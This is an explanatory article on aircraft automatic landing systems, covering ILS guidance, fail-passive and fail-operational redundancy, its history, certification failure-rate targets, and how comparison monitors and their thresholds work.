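# Fail-passive and fail-operational redundancy: how automatic landing earned its authority, and whether learned systems can make the same case

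## Automatic landing and the seconds in which a pilot cannot help

In an automatic landing, or autoland, the autopilot flies the final approach, the touchdown and usually the run along the runway while the pilots supervise. British government engineers developed the technique after the Second World War, largely because winter fog could close London's main airport for days at a time. Airlines can also use it in clear weather, but its purpose is still to land when the crew cannot see well enough to do so by hand. During the last few seconds of such a landing, the pilots may have no useful view of the runway and, if the equipment fails, very little time to correct the problem. Regulators allow these landings because of an argument about what the system does after a fault and how rarely it fails completely. People who want to give similar authority to neural networks, driverless cars and AI agents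 face much the same questions.

### From 1,000 feet to taxi speed

Guidance usually comes from the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio transmitters on the airfield. The localizer stands beyond the far end of the runway and marks the extended centreline. The glideslope transmitter stands beside the runway, roughly 1,000 ft from the near end, and marks a descent path of about three degrees. Each transmitter sends two overlapping beams, one carrying a 90 Hz tone and the other a 150 Hz tone, and a receiver in the aircraft compares the strengths of the tones. They are equal when the aircraft is on the path. Any difference between them shows how far off the aircraft is and in which direction, and the autopilot steers to correct the error.

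The lobes fan out from a point, so the same imbalance corresponds to a smaller distance from the beam's centre as the aircraft gets closer. The *Presidential Address* (1989) to the Royal Institute of Navigation, on aids to all-weather landing, calls this the "homing quality" of the radio beam, a phrase borrowed from the previous year's president, J. E. D. Williams.

The aircraft should have settled on both beams by 1,000 ft above the runway. *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in May 2026, sets out how closely the aircraft should hold them. From 1,000 ft down to 300 ft, the sideways error should stay within 50 microamperes. This is the current that drives the needle on the cockpit deviation indicator, and 150 microamperes moves the needle to full travel. Below 300 ft, the limit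 tightens to 25 microamperes for 95% of the time. The vertical limit from 300 ft to the start of the flare is 35 microamperes or 12 ft, whichever is greater, also for 95% of the time. Airspeed has to stay within five knots of the approach speed, gusts aside, until the throttles close.

An aircraft that followed the glideslope into the ground would hit it at nearly 12 ft a second, and designers usually build the structure to withstand up to 10 ft a second. So the system has to flare, raising the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown. To do this it needs the aircraft's height, which it gets from a radio altimeter that bounces radio waves off the ground directly below. At about 50 ft, the system begins the flare and the autothrottle brings the engines back to idle.

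The altimeter measures the distance to whatever is beneath the aircraft, which may be a beach or a hillside before the runway. The FAA therefore has applicants test their systems against a 20 ft sea wall 200 ft short of the runway threshold (the start of the landing surface) and a 12.5% slope that ends at the same spot.

In a crosswind the aircraft approaches with its nose pointing partly into the wind, and it has to turn into line with the runway before the wheels touch. Pilots usually do this by lowering one wing and sideslipping, and an automatic system should behave in a way a pilot would recognise. After touchdown the system lowers the nosewheel and follows the localizer along the centreline. The rudder steers at first but becomes less effective as the aircraft slows, so nosewheel steering may have to take over. The system's task ends when the aircraft reaches a safe taxi speed, around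 30 knots.

For analysis, the FAA counts a landing as safe if the aircraft touches down between 200 ft and 3,000 ft past the threshold, with its outboard wheels no more than 70 ft from the centreline. On a runway 150 ft wide, the 70 ft limit leaves 5 ft of pavement outside the wheels.

### What the crew must see, and when

Airports report visibility in fog as runway visual range (RVR), the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. Approaches are categorised by RVR and by the height at which the crew must be able to see the runway or its lights. In Category I that height is 200 ft or more, and the RVR limit was about 600 m when airlines first adopted automatic landing. Category II goes down to 100 ft and an RVR of 1,000 ft (300 m). Its upper height limit is 200 ft in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) definition and 150 ft in the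 FAA's. Category III covers everything lower, including approaches with no minimum height. Regulators used to divide it into IIIA, for an RVR down to about 700 ft, and IIIB and IIIC, for worse visibility. ICAO has since dropped those subdivisions, but the early approvals used them.

The height in these definitions is the decision height. A pilot who reaches it without seeing the required lights or markings must immediately abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). Some Category III approaches use an alert height as well, or instead. Under the ICAO definition, which the FAA uses, the pilot must go around if a redundant part of the landing system or the relevant ground equipment fails above the alert height. If the failure happens below that height, the landing continues with the equipment that still works.

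Decision height and alert height are easily confused because both are heights near the ground at which a go-around may follow. At decision height, whether to continue depends on what the pilot can see, because the pilot might have to finish the landing by hand. Alert height requires nothing to be visible and depends on the condition of the equipment, so it makes sense only for a system that can lose a part and still land.

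Even when the pilot sees something, it may not be much. At a height of 100 ft on a three-degree path, the point where the path meets the runway is some 1,900 ft ahead, almost twice as far as a pilot can see in an RVR of 1,000 ft. At 130 knots an aircraft covers that 1,000 ft in about four and a half seconds.

### Nine seconds, or seventeen

An airliner at about 130 knots on a three-degree path descends at roughly 700 ft a minute, or 11.7 ft a second. It reaches the runway from 100 ft in 8.6 seconds and from 200 ft in 17.1. The flare adds a little to both times. When the FAA assesses how likely a failure is, it counts the time from 100 ft to touchdown for a system that disconnects after a fault, and from 200 ft for one that can keep operating.

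If something breaks at 100 ft, the pilot has to notice, work out what has gone wrong (or at least that the problem is in the autopilot), take the controls, and correct the flight path. The correction alone may take all the time available. If a small sideways correction takes ten seconds to make and settle, the aircraft travels about 2,200 ft in that time. At a height of 100 ft it has only 1,900 ft left to travel before touchdown, compared with 5,700 ft at a height of 300 ft.

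How quickly the crew notices a fault depends on the fault. If the equipment detects its own failure, it should immediately warn the crew with a sound both pilots can hear and a light in front of each. A slow drift that sets off no warning is much harder to notice. In fog, the pilot may not be able to see the runway, which in clear air would appear to slide sideways.

A pilot can decide to go around more quickly than they can decide on a correction, but the aircraft keeps sinking while the engines spool up and the nose rises. The FAA accepts that an aircraft going around from low height may touch the runway unintentionally, and it wants applicants to measure the height lost, typically in about ten test go-arounds supplemented by simulation. It also wants a go-around to be possible from any point before touchdown without exceptional skill or strength.

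The worst sort of fault for this purpose is a hardover, which drives a control surface to its limit. With only one autopilot channel there is nothing to oppose it except the pilot. Some invented but fairly mild numbers show why that could be tolerable in cruise and not here. Say the fault pushes the aircraft downward at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 ft per second per second, and the pilot needs three seconds to react and then pulls up equally hard. If *a* is the acceleration and *T* the delay, the aircraft drops ½*aT*² below its intended path before the pilot acts and the same again during the recovery:

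½*aT*² + ½*aT*² = *aT*² = 8 × 3² = 72 ft

In cruise, the fault jolts the aircraft hard and drops it 72 ft, with several miles of air still below. On approach, the aircraft also loses height through its normal descent. If the fault strikes at 100 ft, the aircraft is down to 29 ft and sinking at almost 36 ft a second by the time the pilot begins to pull. It hits the ground less than a second later at about 28 ft a second, nearly three times the structural limit. If the fault strikes at 200 ft, the pilot stops the plunge at 58 ft, but the aircraft is then 72 ft below the glide path. On a three-degree slope, that means it is heading for a point about 1,400 ft short of the intended one, which is short of the runway, and the pilot has five seconds left to correct it.

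(Real autopilots have limits on how hard they can push, and a real pilot with hands on the controls may react faster. Halve the delay to a second and a half and the total drop falls to 18 ft, which is survivable from 100 ft. So the conclusion hangs on the reaction time, and a safety argument that depends on every pilot reacting in a second and a half, in fog, after an uneventful approach, isn't one that many people would want to sign.)

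Applicants must still demonstrate to the FAA that after a total loss of the automatic system, the pilot can disconnect it and either land by hand or go around. The pilot's ability to do so depends on the crew learning of the fault at once and on the autopilot releasing control before it upsets the aircraft. Designers have to ensure both, and they do so by using more than one channel.

A channel, or lane, is one complete path from sensors through a computer to the actuator that moves a control surface. Each channel can fly the aircraft alone.

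A duplex system has two channels. If their outputs differ, one of them must be wrong, though the difference alone doesn't reveal which.

A triplex system has three channels. When one departs from the other two, the pair that agree can outvote it and disconnect it.

After a fault, a fail-passive system disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim, without significantly disturbing its path or attitude. The pilot must then take over, so fail-passive landings need a decision height.

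After any single fault below the alert height, a fail-operational system completes the landing on its remaining channels. It must still track the beams, line up with the runway, flare and touch down within the safe landing limits.

### From one channel to Category III

The Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU), which the British government set up in 1945 and 1946, settled on full automation early. Taylor's *Automatic Blind Landing* (1945) explained that the unit gave automatic landing, the next big step, priority over better approach aids because bad-weather approaches would become much easier anyway once airports and airlines had adopted ILS. BLEU demonstrated a complete system on a small de Havilland Devon on 3 July 1950. McManus's *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* lists its components as an extended standard autopilot, a radio altimeter and an autothrottle. ILS was not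 yet accurate enough near the ground, so BLEU laid magnetic cables along both sides of the runway for the aircraft to follow in the final stage. Better ILS aerials later made the cables unnecessary.

By October 1958, Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) had made more than 2,000 automatic landings. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959), by the unit's superintendent, reported much better results than manual landings achieved in good visibility. But the system had a single channel, and Charnley named safety and reliability as the outstanding problem for civil use. American officials had preferred to keep the pilot in the loop with better instruments, but they changed their minds after the FAA sent a DC-7 to Britain in 1961 to try BLEU's equipment. That year, Britain's Air Registration Board issued draft airworthiness requirements for automatic landing. ICAO's 1965 visibility categories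 derive from those requirements.

British European Airways (BEA) had meanwhile ordered the Trident, a three-engined jet, with landing in fog in mind. The Trident landing on 10 June 1965 that histories often call the first automatic landing in scheduled passenger service was only partly automatic. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a trade journal notice from the following month, calls it an "Autoflare" landing, made with a duplex system that the Air Registration Board had approved for that use a week earlier. The autopilot controlled pitch, including the flare, while a pilot who could see the runway kept the wings level and the nose straight. The weather that day was fair, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe. *Interior Arrangements* (1964), a description of the Trident's flight deck, had called Autoflare the "initial step" towards a fully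 automatic system. Tridents had been landing fully automatically since March 1964, but only on test flights.

The Trident's landing in fog took place at Heathrow on 4 November 1966, in visibility usually given as 40 metres. (Some accounts say 1964, which is hard to reconcile with an approval for the flare alone in June 1965.) It is less clear how much of the landing was automatic. *The first autoland in commercial service?* also records Pan American's claim that its Boeing 727 made the first landing in scheduled passenger service that was automatic in all three axes, on 27 February 1967. If that claim is correct, the Trident's landing either was not automatic in all three axes or was not on a scheduled passenger flight.

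The first Category III approval went to the French Caravelle and is usually dated 28 December 1968. Two threads on the PPRuNe forum give other dates. *The first autoland in commercial service?* puts French approval for Category IIIA at 2 March 1967, while *Trident Autoland* has the airline Air Inter receiving operational approval in November 1968 and making its first commercial landing in real Category IIIA weather on 9 January 1969. The dates may belong to different approvals, one for the aircraft and one for the airline. The first thread adds that the Caravelle was the only aircraft to receive IIIA approval with a single-channel autopilot, partly because of its low wing loading and gentle attitude in the flare. A forum post is thin evidence, but the claim is not absurd, because one channel can still be fail-passive if a monitor shuts it off cleanly, and a forgiving aircraft gives the pilot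 more room afterwards. The Trident, by then with three channels, received its own Category IIIA approval in May 1972 and Category IIIB approval in 1975.

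## Setting the permitted failure rate

A designer choosing between one, two and three channels needs to know how often the system may fail. For a long time airworthiness rules gave no such figure. According to Tye and Lloyd's *Is it Safe?* (1981), regulators wrote separate, detailed engineering rules for each class of equipment and allowed for failure by asking for a duplicate or a standby, "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". Vincent's *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (2021) illustrates this level of detail with an early code that required designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain couldn't jam or ride over them.

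A rule of that kind works well when there is a history of jammed chains to base it on. Automatic landing had no such history, and it had too many connections and dependencies for anyone to judge its safety by inspection. *The Safety and Reliability of Complex Systems* (1966), by E. Lloyd of Britain's Air Registration Board, distinguishes empirical requirements, which come from engineers' interpretation of past experience, from requirements that start with a selected level of safety and work through the probabilities of the events that threaten it. The Board was applying the second approach to automatic landing and supersonic aircraft. The regulator picks the level, and the designer may meet it in any way that analysis and tests can support.

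### One fatal accident in ten million landings

In March 1960 R. W. Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote a paper for one of the Board's committees on how reliable automatic landing equipment would have to be. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) places it at the start of a long history of statistical safety assessment. The Board issued its draft requirements in November 1961 as Paper 367. *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) gives the full title as *Airworthiness Requirements for Auto-flare and Automatic Landing*, so the draft also covered partial systems like the one on the Trident.

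These requirements stayed provisional for years. Mayes (1968), in *Autolanding and Safety*, wrote that they were not in the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the country's official code. They still existed only as technical notes and working drafts, because the Board was reluctant to set arbitrary rules for such a new operation.

The Board had nevertheless settled on a number. Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* gives the requirement as a risk of a fatal accident during the automatic landing manoeuvre of less than one in ten million landings. Lumsden was a scientist at BLEU from 1966 to 1974, but this is a later history, not the requirement itself. *The necessity for all weather operations*, an article from when VC10 airliners were making automatic landings only in good visibility, also gives the Board's target as one in ten million and calls it "a higher level than yet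 attained". Paper 367 is the most likely source of the figure, since it was the Board's first set of requirements for automatic landing.

The usual explanation of the target is that human pilots were having roughly one fatal landing accident per million landings and the Board wanted automatic landing to be ten times safer. That fits the remark about a level not yet attained. But the explanation is uncertain, because the pilots' accident rate depends heavily on which airlines, years and kinds of accident are counted, and the factor of ten looks more like a policy choice than a measurement.

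The accident rate for human pilots can be measured by counting accidents, because airlines make millions of landings. An automatic system has no such record when its developers apply for approval. If BLEU's first 2,000 automatic landings had all been free of fatal accidents, they would have shown with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 670. (For a run with no accidents, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of landings.) Showing that the rate was below one in ten million would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, or about 820 years at a hundred landings a day. The Board therefore had to accept a rate calculated from the failure rates of components.

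The target is a rate of fatal accidents, not equipment failures, so a fault doesn't count toward it if the pilot lands safely. A designer can therefore make faults rarer or make their consequences milder, and usually has to do some of both.

On the pessimistic assumption that any failure in the last 17 seconds kills people, a single autopilot could meet the target only if it failed no more than once in about 47,000 hours (17.1 seconds multiplied by ten million), which is more than five years of continuous running. Elliott Brothers, which made the VC10's autopilot, chose two monitored autopilots instead. According to Lumsden, analysis had shown that this arrangement reduced the reliability required of each one to a practical level. The company also carefully isolated the two from each other, since a fault that reached both would undo the benefit. The target thus allowed the company to choose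 between the two designs before anyone had flown the finished system.

### From landing to every system on the aircraft

Concorde carried the method further. Its many complex systems depended on one another, and Vincent credits the aircraft with speeding up the demand for stated safety objectives. The idea spread quickly, judging by the documents Tait lists. In January 1969 the Board issued Paper 484, a proposed method for assessing the airworthiness of systems in general. A supersonic transport standard on objectives and system analysis followed that July. The British code for aeroplanes was reissued in November 1971, and the joint European code, JAR-25, reached its third change in December 1976.

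American rules moved in the same direction. They had long covered only single failures of the control system, but a 1970 amendment added combinations of failures. Some of its wording came from tentative requirements for an American supersonic transport. The general American rule for aircraft systems is now section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness standards, and Europe has a close counterpart with the same number. Both require a failure to be rarer the worse its effect would be.

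| Effect of the failure | Permitted class | Average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | Probable | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major: significantly smaller margins, or a workload that makes the crew less effective | Remote | No more than about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a large loss of margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people on board | Extremely remote | No more than about 1 in 10 million |
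| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | No more than about 1 in a billion |

The rule describes the permitted failure rates in words, and the accompanying guidance gives the numbers. Under a second condition, no single failure, however low its calculated probability, may cause a catastrophic one. This condition protects against errors in the calculation, which can be large. If the designer has underestimated how often one part fails, the rest of the system can still prevent a catastrophe.

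The Board's target and the figure for "extremely remote" are both one in ten million, but they measure different things. The Board's target was for fatal accidents per automatic landing, while "extremely remote" refers to a failure condition per flight hour. A failure condition is a failure described by its effect on the aircraft, such as loss of automatic control near the ground, whichever part caused it. To convert a chance per flight to an average per flight hour, an analyst divides it by the length of the flight in hours. If a failure condition has a one in a billion chance of occurring during the landing, and the flight lasts two hours, its average is one in two billion per hour.

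### Where one in a billion comes from

The standard derivation has three steps. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours from all causes. Roughly one in ten of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which gives one per ten million hours, and regulators reasoned that a new design ought to do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

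10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ for all systems together

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ for each

Nobody can check whether an aircraft meets the total limit of one in ten million until the numerical analysis of every system is finished, and by then the design is complete. The team working on the landing system needs its own limit much earlier. Regulators therefore divided the total in advance, which meant guessing how many failure conditions would share it. They assumed a hundred and openly called the number arbitrary.

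The other inputs are also uncertain. Vincent starts from about four accidents per million hours, a worldwide figure for the 1970s. With one in ten due to systems, that gives four per ten million hours. He then sets the objective at one per ten million, arguing that it should improve on the record, and arrives at the same one in a billion despite starting from a rate four times higher. Without that reduction, the allowance for each failure condition would have been four in a billion.

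The number of failure conditions makes a bigger difference. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list exchange, Ladkin (2024) replied to Phil Koopman, who thought the assumed number might be ten but wasn't sure he remembered correctly. The same argument with ten conditions would have set the limit at one in a hundred million. Using Vincent's unrounded four as well would have made it four in a hundred million, forty times looser than the actual rule.

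An equal split is also odd because some failure conditions are much harder to make rare than others, and a rational budget would give them a larger share. The per-condition limit also doesn't stop an aircraft from having more than a hundred such conditions. A type with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual test and have three times the intended total failure rate. In practice many conditions should fall well below the limit, which lowers the total, but the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the rates.

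Ladkin quotes a different justification from *Systematic Safety* (1982), also by Lloyd and Tye. They wanted catastrophic system failures "virtually never" to occur in the whole life of a fleet, and checked whether a rate of one in a billion hours for each catastrophic condition would achieve that. They again assumed 100 such conditions, which makes the total rate one in ten million hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 300,000 hours a year, so one of the conditions would occur about once in 33 years.

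Fleets have grown since then, and a failure rate that meant "virtually never" for 100 aircraft doesn't mean that for 10,000. Ladkin puts the number of Boeing 787s in service at 1,115 and the number of 737s delivered at between 11,000 and 12,000. With the same 3,000 hours a year and hundred failure conditions, the 787 fleet could expect one catastrophic system failure about every three years, and 10,000 aircraft of one type could expect three a year. These are upper limits, calculated as if every condition used its full allowance. The second figure also doesn't apply directly to the 737, because its several generations have different systems.

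Howard made a related complaint in 1992. The fatal accident rate of large jets had barely changed in more than 15 years while the world fleet grew, so accidents would increase if the rate stayed the same. Regulators had been assessing each part of air transport in isolation, and he wanted numerical targets for the whole system, including traffic control and airline operations.

The limit is still useful. It is strict enough to rule out any system in which the failure of one ordinary component can kill everyone on board, and designers know it before they start. No test programme can confirm that a system meets it, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Setting it at four in a billion instead of one would make little difference to most designs. Its weakness is that the analysis used to show a design meets it can become outdated. Vincent points out that no systematic process exists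 for checking whether the assumptions in a safety assessment still hold through an aircraft type's working life. Investigators may recheck them after an accident, but he wants regulators and manufacturers to check them continuously, using data from aircraft in service.

### The limits now in force

The FAA issued its current guidance on automatic landing, Advisory Circular 20-191, on 20 May 2026. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules, and applicants may propose another. The European equivalent is Issue 2 of CS-AWO, the specifications for all-weather operations from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2022). Both documents limit how often a fail-passive system may be lost and set a much stricter limit for a fail-operational system.

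| System and event | FAA, AC 20-191 | EASA, CS-AWO Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-passive: loss of the system | Go-arounds caused by system failure below 100 ft typically fewer than 1 per 1,000 approaches | Loss of automatic control below decision height no more than once per 1,000 approaches |
| Fail-operational: total loss, with a warning to the crew | Extremely remote below 200 ft | Extremely remote below alert height, with no separate limit for losses that give a warning |
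| Fail-operational: total loss, without a warning | Extremely improbable | No separate figure in the fail-operational requirement, though the general rule on system failures still applies |

The one-in-1,000 figure applies to a system that has shut itself off cleanly. EASA requires the equipment to detect and neutralise any fault that isn't extremely remote before the fault significantly affects the trim, flight path or attitude. A fail-passive autopilot is therefore allowed to disconnect fairly often, provided it almost never does so late or after the aircraft has lurched.

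Under the European specification, if a fail-operational system's first fault leaves it unable to keep operating after another, the remaining system must be fail-passive, so that a second fault disconnects it cleanly. EASA also calls for special precautions against redundant parts disengaging, or signalling failure, at the same moment. Without them, the crew could lose the whole system while much of its equipment still worked.

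The FAA applies similar limits after touchdown, when an aircraft moving at well over 100 knots can run off the runway in fog. Total loss of a fail-operational rollout system must be extremely remote. A drop from fail-operational to fail-passive between 200 ft and taxi speed should happen on fewer than one approach in 1,000. For malfunctions that affect only low-speed steering, the FAA sets the limit per landing, as the Board did. The wheels should cross the runway edge no more than once in ten million landings.

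Flight tests can check only the loosest of these figures. The FAA asks for about 100 approaches, and at least 95% of them should end in a successful landing once the aircraft is below 500 ft. That many can expose a system that abandons one approach in ten, but they can't distinguish one loss in 1,000 from one in 300, and they are far too few to test a rate of one in ten million. EASA accepts that applicants may have to supplement the test data with analysis or experience from airline service.

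Failing to meet even the looser kind of limit can end a landing programme. The VC10 qualified for Category II in 1969, but Lumsden reports that its rate of nuisance disconnects, in which a monitor shuts off a system that hasn't failed, never became acceptable for Category III. British Airways decided in 1973 that the programme wasn't viable and removed the facility. The airline's long-distance routes also encountered fog too rarely to justify the cost, which was probably one of the main reasons for the decision.

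### What a warning is worth

On the numbers usually attached to them, extremely remote and extremely improbable differ by a factor of 100. So the FAA lets a fail-operational system suffer total loss 100 times as often if it warns the crew. The pilot accounts for the difference. After a warning, an accident requires the system to fail and the pilot then to fail to land or go around:

10⁻⁷ (loss with a warning) × 1/100 (pilot does not recover) = 10⁻⁹

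If pilots recover from at least 99 of every 100 such losses, the accident rate comes out at one in a billion. Without a warning, the crew may not know that anything is wrong until the aircraft hits the ground, so the calculation gives them no credit and the equipment has to meet the whole limit alone. (The 99 in 100 is an inference from the ratio between the two classes and not a success rate that the FAA assigns to pilots.)

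The credit applies only if the warning arrives in time for the pilot to avoid a catastrophe. The FAA also requires that failure to detect and announce a dangerous malfunction itself be extremely improbable. Otherwise a designer could claim the looser limit by relying on a warning light that seldom worked.

Fail-passive systems depend much more on the pilot. If the system is lost once in 1,000 approaches, the pilot can fail to recover only once in a million takeovers for accidents to stay at one in a billion approaches. Even the Board's old target of one in ten million would allow only one failure in 10,000. The reliability required in practice is lower, because most landings take place in weather where a disconnection is a nuisance at worst, and because a good system disconnects less often than the limit allows. Still, no test programme comes close to measuring pilots to that standard. Regulators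 expect about ten test go-arounds, and ten successes in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of one in four.

The case for a fail-passive landing therefore depends more on making the pilot's task easy than on measuring how often pilots fail at it. Decision height and the requirement for an undemanding go-around both help make the task easier. EASA also says that the number of manual landings in the demonstration should reflect how likely the automatic system is to be lost below decision height, so a less reliable autopilot should lead to more manual landings and therefore more evidence about the pilot.

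The FAA requires a fail-operational system to alert the crew if it loses a channel above alert height, but to suppress the same alert below that height. By then the aircraft is under control and a few seconds from the ground in fog, and a warning would tempt the pilot to interfere.

### When the pilot cannot take over

Emergency landing systems for light aircraft, by contrast, are designed for a pilot who can no longer fly. The best known is Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, and brakes to a stop.

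When an airliner lands automatically in fog, its pilots could instead have diverted to an airport with clear weather, so a fatal failure kills people who would otherwise have been safe. When a light aircraft's only pilot is unconscious and nobody else on board can fly, the aircraft will crash without an emergency landing system. A system that failed once in every 100 uses would still save the aircraft the other 99 times.

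The rarity of the need does the rest. As an invented example, suppose that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and that the system then fails once in 1,000 attempts:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

That matches the airliner figure, using equipment no more dependable than a fail-passive autopilot has to be. Manufacturers seldom publish the failure analysis behind an approval, so this is a reconstruction of how such a case can work, not Garmin's own argument. It covers only the failure to land when needed. A system that took control from a healthy pilot, or failed to return it, could cause an accident on any flight. The rarity of incapacitation doesn't reduce that risk, so this kind of failure needs a much stricter limit, which is one reason for giving the pilot a simple way to cancel the system.

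The first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engined turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both had put on oxygen masks and had decided to leave the system engaged because they faced a complex situation that included mountainous terrain and icing.

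## Two channels that compare and disconnect: systems that hand back control

An airliner landing in fog normally has two pilots able to take over, so its autopilot can disconnect after a fault instead of finishing the landing. The equipment has to detect the fault quickly and release the controls without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilots need enough height and visibility to land or climb away. Engineers had workable solutions for the equipment by the early 1960s, but American regulators did not accept until 1977 that pilots could take over in Category III weather.

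### How a comparison exposes a fault

In a duplex system, each channel makes its own measurements and works out its own command, such as how far the elevator should move. A comparison monitor, or comparator, subtracts one command from the other. Healthy channels never agree exactly, because their sensors and components differ slightly, so small differences have no effect. If the difference stays above a threshold for a set time, the comparator disconnects both channels and the crew gets a warning.

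The system disconnects both channels, even though one still works, because comparing them doesn't show which one has failed. If one channel calls for 2° of up elevator and the other for 5°, either command could be right, since a gust might just have pushed the nose down. Averaging the two would pass on half the error, and picking one would be a guess. Keeping the healthy channel requires a third source of information, which fail-operational systems have.

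The second channel also makes disconnections more frequent. If each channel fails once in 5,000 hours, and a failure in either disconnects both, the pilots lose the autopilot about once in 2,500 hours. But they get a warning and the autopilot releases the controls cleanly, whereas a single unmonitored channel might have driven the elevator to its limit when it failed.

Elliott, the maker of the VC10's autopilots, relied mainly on comparison. Howard (1963) explained why in *The Practical Design and Testing of the Automatic Monitoring System in the VC 10*. Engineers can check some parts directly, for example by confirming that a voltage is present. They can't easily do that with the flare command, which changes continuously with height and has no fixed correct value, so they compare it with the output of a second computer doing the same calculation.

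Comparison also makes the safety analysis much shorter. Analysts would otherwise have to trace every way each part could fail, and Howard thought the number of combinations could become "astronomical". Comparison lets them ignore how a part inside one channel fails, provided the fault produces a difference, and concentrate on the comparator and the few places where one fault could affect both sides of the comparison.

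Elliott gave the two sides separate connectors, power supplies and air-pressure probes, so that ice or an insect in one probe couldn't affect both. The pilot's pitch control was harder to separate. It turned two electrical sensors, one for each side, on a shared shaft. If a solenoid failed during an automatic landing, a spring would snap both sensors to centre at once. Both sides would then receive the same false command, and the comparator might not detect the fault. Elliott therefore added a switch that disconnected the autopilot whenever the centring mechanism moved.

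The comparator can fail too, and a silent failure is the dangerous kind. In Elliott's design, agreement between the two sides produced an alternating signal that kept an amplifier oscillating, and the oscillation held two relays closed. A disagreement stopped the oscillation, which opened the relays and disconnected the autopilot. A broken wire or dead component inside the comparator had the same effect, so the crew would lose the autopilot rather than be left with an unmonitored one.

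### One autopilot with its own monitor

The second set of equipment doesn't have to be able to fly the aircraft. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) describes Douglas's proposal to use a single autopilot with a separate failure monitor for Category II approaches in the DC-9. The monitor detected active failures and disconnected the autopilot before a control surface could move significantly. The autopilot also disconnected if the monitor failed, and the wiring prevented the crew from engaging the autopilot if the monitor's relay had stuck.

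Each of the DC-9's two pilots had a flight director, an instrument that shows the steering commands to follow by hand. Saul and Wilson counted the autopilot and the two pilots as three ways of controlling the aircraft, which saved the cost of a second autopilot. They acknowledged that this redundancy was limited by the components all three shared and by the pilots' ability to recognise a failure promptly.

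How much a monitor catches depends on how much of the autopilot's work it repeats. Each VC10 autopilot had a largely duplicated set of computers for comparison, which made it close to a duplex system. Simpler monitors cost less but can miss whole types of fault. The BAC One-Eleven's original autopilot had a device that kept a hardover from adding more than 1 g of acceleration. *The BAC One-Eleven and All Weather Landing* (Webber and Page, 1963) says that low automatic approaches also needed protection, in both roll and pitch, against a "slow over", in which the command drifts away gradually. The original device could not provide this because it limited only hard pushes.

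Designers could also mix the arrangements on one aircraft. The system Smiths was developing alongside the Trident's had three channels in pitch and roll but only two for the rudder. McKinlay explained in *The Flight Development of a Production Automatic Landing System* (1963) that losing the rudder channel was unlikely to endanger the aircraft if the channel disengaged passively.

### Letting go without a jolt

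An aircraft in trim flies steadily with no force on the controls. If it is out of trim, the autopilot has to hold the elevator against a constant force, and when it disconnects, the nose pitches up or down just as the pilot takes over. To prevent this, the autopilot keeps adjusting the trim throughout the approach so that it has little force to release. EASA's *Certification Specifications for All Weather Operations* (2003) required that the pilot be able to disengage the system at any time without forces that might unacceptably disturb the flight path. They also required an audible warning that started at once and continued until the pilot silenced it.

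The comparator's speed matters as much as the trim. In the earlier example of a hardover, the aircraft accelerated downward at 8 ft per second per second, the pilot took three seconds to react, and the aircraft lost 72 ft. Suppose now that a comparator disconnects the autopilot after half a second. By then the aircraft has dropped 1 ft and is sinking 4 ft a second faster than it should. If it keeps that extra sink while the pilot takes a further three seconds to react, it loses another 12 ft, and the recovery costs 1 ft more:

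1 + 12 + 1 = 14 ft

With a full second's delay, the same calculation gives 4 + 24 + 4 = 32 ft. Most of the loss happens after the disconnection, while the pilot is still reacting, and depends on the speed the aircraft picked up beforehand. Another half-second of checking by the comparator therefore adds substantially to the loss.

### Choosing the threshold

Narrowing the threshold catches smaller faults but disconnects healthy systems more often. To illustrate how steep this trade-off is, suppose that the differences between two healthy channels are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the comparator makes 20 independent comparisons in the last 100 ft, about one every 0.43 seconds, and disconnects if any difference exceeds the threshold.

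A healthy difference exceeds 4σ, in one direction or the other, about 6.3 times in 100,000. Over 20 comparisons that comes to:

20 × 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻³

That is 1.3 nuisance disconnects per 1,000 approaches, which would exceed the one-in-1,000 allowance even without any equipment failures. Widening the threshold to 4.5σ cuts the rate to 0.14 per 1,000.

The wider threshold makes each comparison less likely to catch a fault. Suppose a fault adds a steady 3σ to the difference. With a threshold of 4σ, normal variation has to add only one more σ to trigger a disconnection, which happens in 16% of comparisons. With a threshold of 4.5σ, it has to add 1.5σ, which happens in 6.7%.

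| Threshold | Nuisance disconnects per 1,000 approaches | Chance that a steady 3σ fault goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 53 | About 1 in a million |
| 4σ | 1.3 | 3% |
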